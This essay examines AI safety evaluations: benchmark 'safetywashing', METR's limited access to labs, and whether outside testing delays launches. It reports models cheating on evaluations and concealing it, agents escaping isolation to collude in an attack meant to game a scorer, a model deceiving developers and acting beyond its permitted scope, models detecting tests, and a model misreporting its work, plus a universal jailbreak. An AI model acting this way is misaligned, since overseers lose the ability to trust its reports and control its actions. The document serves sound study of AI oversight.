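This number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the table. Meta's Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −100 per cent means the reverse order. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

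| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
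| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. They say Google DeepMind made this mistake with part of a bias test called BBQ, which the test's makers had included only for comparison. Other researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

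The choice of metric can greatly change how closely a model's calibration appears to track its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. The Brier score, a common way to measure calibration, also rewards being right more often. A model that is always 50 per cent sure and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent sure and right nine times out of ten. But their Brier scores, calculated only on whether each answer is right, are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20 per cent between accuracy and calibration error alone.

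A high correlation between scores on a safety test and general capability does not prove that safety research produced a spillover, because more capable models could do better on the test even if nobody had ever done safety research. A spillover requires safety work to improve capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, without being any larger. But RLHF made InstructGPT slightly worse on some standard capability tests until they adjusted the training. So a safety method can raise the score on a test that correlates closely with capability without making the model better at everything else.

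A low correlation does not rule out a spillover either. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability in this study, but a company may be unwilling to launch a product without it. Christiano's critic believed the same about RLHF. The work on induction heads led to H3, although nobody was trying to raise a safety score.

The correlations are also less exact than they look. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation stronger than about 39 per cent, positive or negative, one time in twenty (calculated from the sample size), and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low. Companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would make capability and safety rise together. That probably doesn't fully explain the correlations, because TruthfulQA still had a 70 per cent correlation with capability among models without chatbot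 training.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should choose problems that will remain as models grow, and that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark should report how closely its scores correlate with general capabilities. This advice is useful to funders, who can ask whether a project is likely to achieve anything that a bigger model would not. But they go too far in calling theories of alignment a "counterproductive" guide to research, because a poor benchmark may only mean that nobody has yet found a good way to test the theory.

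To measure a spillover directly, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a safety method, compare what each version can do and how much customers want it, and then find out which developers adopted the method. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared what models could do with and without RLHF, but the experiment could not show how soon another company would have trained models this way.

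## What METR's tests before model launches amounted to

Critics of METR complain that its tests make a launch look responsible, and rarely accuse it of making models more capable. How fair the first criticism is depends partly on what METR examined, how much the companies let it see, and who could stop it from publishing.

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked. Wikipedia's *METR* names Beth Barnes as the founder. According to METR, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organization, and in December it took its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

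### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It mainly wanted to know whether a model could survive on its own by copying itself to new computers, getting money and other resources, and preventing people from shutting it down. It published its account on 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

OpenAI described the work in GPT-4's system card, the document on abilities and risks that a company publishes with a new model. The testers found GPT-4 ineffective at surviving on its own. OpenAI added that the testers could not train the model further for the task and had not tested the final version, which was better at solving problems. The reassuring result therefore applied to a weaker model than the one the public received. OpenAI also stated that taking part in its testing programme did not mean endorsing its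 release plans.

METR later clarified that nobody should describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called the work informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about release. Someone at METR said the clarification was meant to correct a belief that METR officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn everyone if it saw something really concerning.

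### How little access evaluators had in 2024

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, checked the public record and found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Many people in AI safety still assumed that METR regularly saw models before their launch. The only recent case Stein-Perlman could find of a company giving a specialist evaluator early access was Google DeepMind's, to Britain's AI Safety Institute, and he considered that access minimal.

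He did not count "red-teaming", in which companies invite outside experts to try to make a model misbehave. Each expert typically spends about ten hours on this, while an evaluation team may spend about 10,000 hours building its tests. He had at first overlooked Google's use of outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. These groups had several weeks for testing and could switch off the safety filters. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week.

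The companies' reasons were partly practical. Anthropic said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support. A commenter who seemed to have inside knowledge said that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, and that both organizations kept changing the people responsible. Another commenter had heard from someone at an AI company that outside evaluators were slow, and worse than the company at finding out what its models could do. METR admitted that it could not promise every company a thorough evaluation at short notice, but thought the companies' reluctance to share access was the bigger obstacle.

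Stein-Perlman's finding no longer describes METR's position. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a company. All but one of those 12 date from August 2024 or later. The other three reports cover Chinese models that METR tested without their developers' involvement. A partnership does not always mean a test before launch. METR published its report on GPT-4o almost three months after OpenAI released the model. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free use of the models.

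### Approval, redaction and the limits of testing at launch

By late 2025 METR could publish its findings when a model came out, with the developer's permission. METR wrote its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long.

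Sato, who works at METR, said that another report for OpenAI, apparently the one on GPT-5, left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the cuts had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. If this was the GPT-5 report, OpenAI received the interim findings six days before the launch, which left little time to act on any bad news.

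METR had itself become doubtful about concentrating on the launch. A crash test makes sense for a car because the main danger is to the people who will use it, but a powerful AI model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before public release does little about three dangers:

- thieves may steal the model's parameters;
- employees may misuse it in secret;
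- the model may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

METR wanted companies to forecast what their next models could do, and to test each model for dangerous abilities before many employees used it. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary, but not sufficient.

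METR then began to review the companies' own arguments about risk. In October 2025 it assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little danger of sabotage, and agreed with the conclusion (METR, 2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, which someone at METR wrote was more access than METR had ever had for an evaluation. In March 2026 METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). But it disputed parts of the reasoning and worried that the model may have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested.

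In May, METR (2026) went further, saying that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. So METR could publish a clear disagreement with a company it depended on for access. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so neither review could have affected the decision to launch it.

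### GPT-5.6 Sol

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. But METR could not get a reliable time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

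METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting every cheat as a failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The problem extended beyond Sol. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reviewed models already open to the public in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and wrote that capabilities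 relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure".

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own headline measurement could not establish it, and part of the supporting evidence came from the company being evaluated.

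METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported cases of Sol cheating and hiding what it had done, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if a later model seemed better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Without deep access to the company's internal systems, testers who see a model just before launch cannot tell whether it behaves better or has only learned to hide its misbehaviour.

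OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the text. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

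No decision is known to have depended on METR's test of Sol. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI opened Sol to selected partners on 26 June, the same day METR published its findings. OpenAI limited the first release, but it attributed the limit to a government process for access to new models and said it expected wider availability within weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer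 worked so that they could cheat it.

The attack illustrated METR's warning of January 2025. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so no test before a public launch would have covered it. The rest ran on Sol, which METR had reported on less than two weeks before the agents began exchanging messages. METR noted Sol's tendency to cheat and conceal, but focused on what the model could do.

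Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, or how the agents' misbehaviour had arisen during training. They also could not examine the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under examination. Just before the investigation began, METR published its view of what a thorough inquiry would involve. According to the news site The Decoder, such an inquiry would include tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs, and METR thought it could take weeks or months.

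Access improved as the work went on. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and used a much simpler rule, giving them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. METR estimated from a sample of messages that the agents in its final collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. METR could not run the internal model itself, though OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

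Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR caught them making errors, expected that it had missed others, and could not rule out that they had lied. These problems cast more doubt on the explanations of the attacking agents' motives than on the basic facts, which the investigators could check against the message board.

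OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had more than a hundred, and METR paraphrased some of the others in the public one. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

The investigators also admitted to feeling pressure that didn't come from a contract. They knew that if this investigation went badly, a company might hesitate to invite outsiders after the next incident, and this influenced some of their choices in drafting and editing. They still stood by their conclusions, but outsiders cannot tell which choices were affected.

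OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. No decision about OpenAI's models is known to have depended on METR's findings. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

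### Ten days with a model, eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before launching it in September 2026. METR (2026) wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not check whether Anthropic had followed its own safety policy or assess whether the model had good or bad intentions.

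Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. The launch announcement described METR's role more loosely. According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, Anthropic named METR among the outside evaluators when it said it had tested the model thoroughly for safety, then said the model was less likely to exceed the limits people set for it. METR's summary did not cover that kind of behaviour. Anthropic used METR's work to support its account of the model, but there is no public evidence that it would have delayed the launch if METR's findings had been different.

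At the same time, METR was doing a much deeper study of Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the findings, which METR published on 5 November. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If both central estimates are right, AI alone had raised the pace about 1.8 times. This is consistent with the system card, but much closer to a doubling than a reader of the card might have assumed.

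A test of Opus 5.5 could not have produced this result, because the pace of progress inside a company also depends on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three such models, which finished training between July and October.

Deeper access did not give the public much more to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR conceded that readers would have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers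 how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the full evidence would have caused a capability spillover. But the redactions also spare Anthropic from outside scrutiny, and readers cannot judge whether the danger justified them without seeing what was removed.

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR more freedom under a separate arrangement announced in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.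 Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and those with the lowest of its three access levels need its approval to publish.

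## Whether outside evaluations make launches look safer than they are

Besides METR, the adviser to ControlAI criticises Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. The adviser complains in the essay about the burden of proof and the testers' dependence on companies, and also argues that test results achieve little without laws that make companies act on them.

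The adviser suggests ControlAI itself, along with similar campaigns by MIRI and PauseAI, as an alternative to this work. The essay discloses this interest. The interest is a reason to check the adviser's facts carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The laws that testing was meant to serve

The adviser's main target is Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a plan that Lee Sharkey and colleagues wrote before he left for Goodfire. They reasoned that without good tests, a company might release a dangerous model without knowing it was dangerous, so its first attempt at making such a model safe would have to succeed. If testers catch the fault during training or before release, the company can try again. A striking demonstration, such as showing that a model can hack better than any person, might also persuade politicians to pass safety laws or slow AI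 down. Apollo wanted auditors to examine companies' training plans, security and decision-making, as well as finished models.

Apollo listed the assumptions behind this plan, including that the law would require independent outside audits and action after a worrying result. Apollo admitted that if its assumptions were wrong, auditing might be a poor use of people's time, or would at least have to change a great deal. The adviser replies that no such laws exist, so the plan fails by Apollo's own standard.

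The reader who answered that laws do exist also listed laws in Texas and South Korea but gave no example of testers helping to get one passed, so that part of the defence is hard to assess.

Apollo's assumption was about outside audits and action after a bad result, not just the existence of AI laws. Another reader pointed to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which calls for external evaluations of the most serious risks. California and New York left mandatory audits out of their laws. California's SB 53 does indirectly affect what happens after a bad result, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published safety policies, and nine of those policies included conditions for halting a launch. A company covered by SB 53 could therefore break the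 law by launching a model after a test result that its own framework treats as a reason to stop.

That is more than the adviser allowed for, but still far from what Apollo had in mind. The company writes the framework and usually judges for itself whether a result meets the conditions. All 12 policies also provide for later changes.

Other readers thought the adviser had the order backwards, because it is easier for lawmakers to require a working test that already exists than one nobody has invented. Lawmakers could instead create a powerful agency and let it settle the technical details later, but one reader thought this would take more political will and might produce a slow bureaucracy that achieved little.

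This is a good defence of developing tests, but a weaker one of running them on the companies' terms for years, because people who need a company's cooperation may become reluctant to ask for laws the company dislikes. The same reader felt something was wrong with the relationship between testers and companies, but pointed out that the adviser had not shown how it made regulation less likely.

### Who has to prove what

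The burden of proof matters because tests often leave open whether a model is safe. Apollo acknowledged that current methods can at best show that a dangerous ability is present, not that it is absent. AISI likewise states that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". If testers spend two weeks with a model and find nothing alarming, they still haven't shown that it is safe. The launch then goes ahead if the public has to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove safety.

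The adviser thinks companies should have to prove beyond any doubt that their research will not kill everyone, since leading experts have warned that it might. The adviser argues that by testing one model at a time, testers accept that companies may continue until somebody finds a danger.

One reader answered that the burden of proof was already on the public before outside evaluators became involved. In countries such as Britain and the United States, a company can sell a product without permission unless a law requires it, and anyone who wants such a law has to persuade legislators. The reader compared AI with medicines. American companies could once sell whatever drugs they liked, and the government didn't make them prove that a new drug was safe and effective until 1962. That change followed public anger over a particular disaster, but it also built on earlier rules and an existing agency.

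Testers did not create the legal position, as the reader says. They could still make it more acceptable if officials come to see a few weeks of testing as an adequate substitute for proof. The history of drug regulation supports both sides, because campaigners can point to the public anger and testers to the earlier groundwork.

Testing rules can also put the burden of proof on the company. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. (Both worked at MIRI. This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who opposes slowing AI down.) A developer would have to show, for example, that it had considered all the important ways a model could cause harm, that its test tasks fairly represented the real danger, and that the testers had brought out the model's full abilities. A company could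 fail to meet this standard even if no test had found anything wrong. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions.

Some testing in 2026 already came closer to this than the adviser's description suggests. METR put the burden of proof on Anthropic in May when it objected that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In August OpenAI tightened controls on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. That is a precautionary standard, though OpenAI was applying its own policy and no law required this.

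### How independent are the testers?

The adviser doubts the evaluators' independence because of their staff as well as their access. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and senior figures at AISI came from the same two companies. The adviser worries that people with the same training and friends will miss the same dangers, and that testers who may want a job at an AI company will hesitate to criticize one, but doesn't claim that any of them is dishonest.

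One reader replied that financial regulators often come from Wall Street because few other people understand finance well enough, and preferred to criticize decisions rather than associations. Another objected that one of the personal connections in the essay was nine years old. A third thought that connection was stronger evidence than the objector allowed, since testers and developers belong to one social circle with similar beliefs. The need for expertise explains the overlap but doesn't show that it is harmless, which is reason enough to have a few testers from outside the circle.

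The adviser also counted mentions of "extinction" on each organization's website and found none for AISI, one for Apollo and two for METR. The count is weak evidence that testers avoid the subject, because METR's description of its mission refers to the risk of "a global catastrophe".

In 2023, Apollo warned that testers who depend on a few large customers have a reason to please them, and compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It thought the best remedy was for regulators, not the companies, to choose the auditors. The warning now applies more directly to Apollo, which announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

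Taxpayers fund AISI, so it can't lose a customer, which is one of the pressures Apollo described. But it can still lose access, and it has no power to stop a launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that OpenAI and other companies allow AISI to test their models but have no obligation to listen to it.

### From a test report to less pressure for restraint

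Three things must happen for outside testing to do harm by making a launch look safer than it is. Somebody must report that an outside body tested the model, an audience must take the report as approval, and people who would otherwise have pressed for delay or regulation must press less hard.

Reports of this kind are easy to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes work with Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. To test whether such reports change anybody's mind, which is harder to show, researchers could randomly assign people to read a launch announcement with or without a sentence about outside testing, then ask how safe the model seemed and whether the government should delay it. A third version could include an unfavourable result. Neither the adviser nor the readers who replied cited such a study.

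The limited evidence comes mostly from people in the field. Many of them believed that METR was overseeing the leading companies, until METR corrected them. This shows that even well-informed people can overestimate how much testing happens, but not that they thought the models were safe. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker warned that audits can become "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence", but had not measured this risk. In law, Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *The Standards Metaphor*, consider how talk of "standards" for AI can help legitimize a way of governing it, and where such talk obscures important policy decisions.

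The evaluator Apollo Research told the American standards agency NIST that independent evaluations would increase public confidence, as it recounts in *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem*. In its 2023 plan, Apollo also expected good audits to make AI a less risky investment, attract more money and encourage wider use, all of which it counted as benefits. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress is harmful should count the extra investment as a drawback, even when the audit is honest and its conclusion correct.

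Apollo wrote that audits might do more harm than good overall if companies used them as "fig leaves", relied on auditors instead of doing their own safety work, or pointed to an audit to escape liability after an accident. It believed that careful communication and better tests could keep these risks small. But the tester doesn't control how a company presents the result, or how much of it a journalist has room to explain.

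A correct result can also mislead. One reader of the essay argued that if people who know little about AI are told that a certain model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe, they may worry too little about the models that come next, and might regret the conversation a few years later. The reader concluded that it can be more cooperative to pass on mainly the alarming facts. That would be a dangerous rule for a tester, because people would soon stop trusting the tester's alarming results.

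Some audiences are harder to reassure. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis for business readers, concluded that the outside tests of Astra added "texture rather than reassurance". Testing may also alarm people, because a product that needs checking for catastrophic risks sounds dangerous. Apollo listed sending this message among the benefits of auditing.

To show that outside testing reduces pressure for restraint, researchers would need something like records of legislators citing a test as a reason to wait, or a comparison of similar launches with and without outside testing. The dispute over SB 1047 is not quite an example, because Amodei argued for waiting on the grounds that the science of testing was young, not that a model had passed a test.

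At least twice in 2026, writers used outside tests to demand more restraint. In April, Transformer cited AISI's work on GPT-5.5 to argue that no developer should decide for itself whether its model is safe to release. In September, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson 2026) cited AISI's findings on Astra to argue that governments should assess models before release. Both articles appeared in Transformer, which follows AI policy closely, so they are weak evidence of how the general public reacts to such tests. But they suggest that an unfavourable report can increase the pressure on companies, so the adviser's argument applies mainly to favourable or vague reports.

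*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when the American environmental regulator found that the company's cars could detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Several governments investigated Volkswagen, and the scandal led to a recall of 8.5 million cars in Europe. AI testers have a similar problem with models that seem to detect when they are being tested, but a tester who discovers this can publish the finding, if their contract allows, and must then rely on the company to act on it.

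Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations provide some information, especially to people who understand what the evaluators tested, and that the usual alternative is to rely on impressions or let companies regulate themselves. The argument is convincing for experts and officials who read the full report. But the objection to testing concerns everyone else, who may learn only that an outside body was involved.

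### Did outside tests hold back any model in 2026?

The adviser wrote that, as far as they knew, outside testing had never blocked, delayed or restricted a model before its launch. In 2026 OpenAI delayed and restricted one model, then cancelled the release of its successor. The adviser's claim depends on whether outside testing influenced those decisions.

Outsiders did influence the safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.5. AISI tested it around its release in April and in six hours found a "universal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that works on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own programme of outside testing had confirmed the fix, but the model went on sale before AISI could properly check the final version. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, did similar work on ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. According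 to OpenAI, CAISI's experts looked for security weaknesses so that the company could fix them.

OpenAI began making decisions about Astra on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes them to internal evaluations over the previous few days, "in addition to expert assessments". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. At the same time, it promised to let government agencies and some safety organizations test the model, which implies that most outside testing was still to come. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* mentions a recent AISI report on harmful behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests, but doesn't claim that the report led to the pause.

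On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and used two previously unknown flaws in a newer version of the test. It also reports that, in expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI did not name the experts or their employers in either announcement, so outsiders may have contributed.

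At least one outside tester reached a milder verdict than OpenAI did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, so a company relying only on Irregular's result might have rated Astra lower. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", but OpenAI's own assessment still gave it more reason for caution than Irregular's did.

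AISI's work pointed the other way. It tested Astra before the launch on 3 September, with OpenAI's standard safeguards turned off, and published a report on 28 September. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software it relies on. It also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security warnings. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway. This all happened in a simulation, and AISI warned that the model's awareness of that could have affected its behaviour.

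| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to reach forbidden targets instead of solving the task | OpenAI | 56% | 0% |
| Completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Succeeded in simulated network attacks | Irregular | 94% | 100% |
| Found and exploited software flaws | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
| Evaded detection | Irregular | 51% | 52% |

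OpenAI's test suggested that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits, while AISI's test suggested that it was much worse. The tests used different tasks, so both results can be correct. In this case, the outside test made the launch look less safe, and a reader who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable an impression. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

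AISI's result did not prevent the launch. Futurum Group's summary of the outside testing includes both the simulated attacks and Apollo's finding that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol. If the system card contained AISI's result from the start, OpenAI knew about it when it released the model. OpenAI added a monitoring system that can stop Astra when the model seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI says it modelled this on its internal monitoring system, and does not credit AISI.

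On 28 September, the same day as AISI's report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarizes the story. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

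AISI had found a similar fault in the previous model, which may have made OpenAI look harder for it in the new one. But no one involved has said so, and according to the reports, OpenAI based the decision on its own tests. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral". On the public evidence, the adviser is still right that no outside evaluation has stopped or delayed a launch, though it is no longer true that companies never hold a model back.

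Testers may deserve some indirect credit for OpenAI's decision to slow development of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy required the slowdown until the company had the right safeguards. METR says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and OpenAI published its first version that December. The adviser criticizes METR for designing these policies for companies to adopt voluntarily instead of for lawmakers to impose, but in this case a voluntary policy had an effect. Still, OpenAI might have written one without METR, and it could have changed the policy instead of slowing down.

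Jackson gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the company got to make the decision. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and rivals had a strong incentive to launch while OpenAI waited. Better tests would not remove that incentive, but a regulator that could hold back any company's unsafe models would at least reduce it.

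### Pledges, an accord and an audit law

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to control the pace of development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic's October agreement with METR shows what such a pledge can mean in practice. It partly addresses the complaint about independence, but a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge.

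Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on the safety of advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The presidential ceremony and official-sounding auditor may therefore reassure the public more than the auditor's powers justify, as the adviser fears. The accord could also get companies used to outside audits and make a later law less controversial, as the defenders of testing hope. The outcome will depend largely on whether the auditors publish their findings.

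Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law, but they do not start until 2028. That is a long wait in a field where only about five months passed between the launch of GPT-5.5 and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay does give auditors time to agree on what an audit should include. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that there were no standards for auditing the safety of AI systems when Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, founded the nonprofit AVERI to help develop some.

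In April, AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill that would have auditors check whether companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer. Such an audit puts more of the burden on the company, which would have to show an outsider that it had followed its policy, but it cannot make a weak policy stronger. Three of the 12 policies that METR examined in December 2025 had no conditions for halting a launch, so those companies could launch a dangerous model without breaking any promise an auditor could check.

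## Epoch AI, the FrontierMath benchmark and Mechanize

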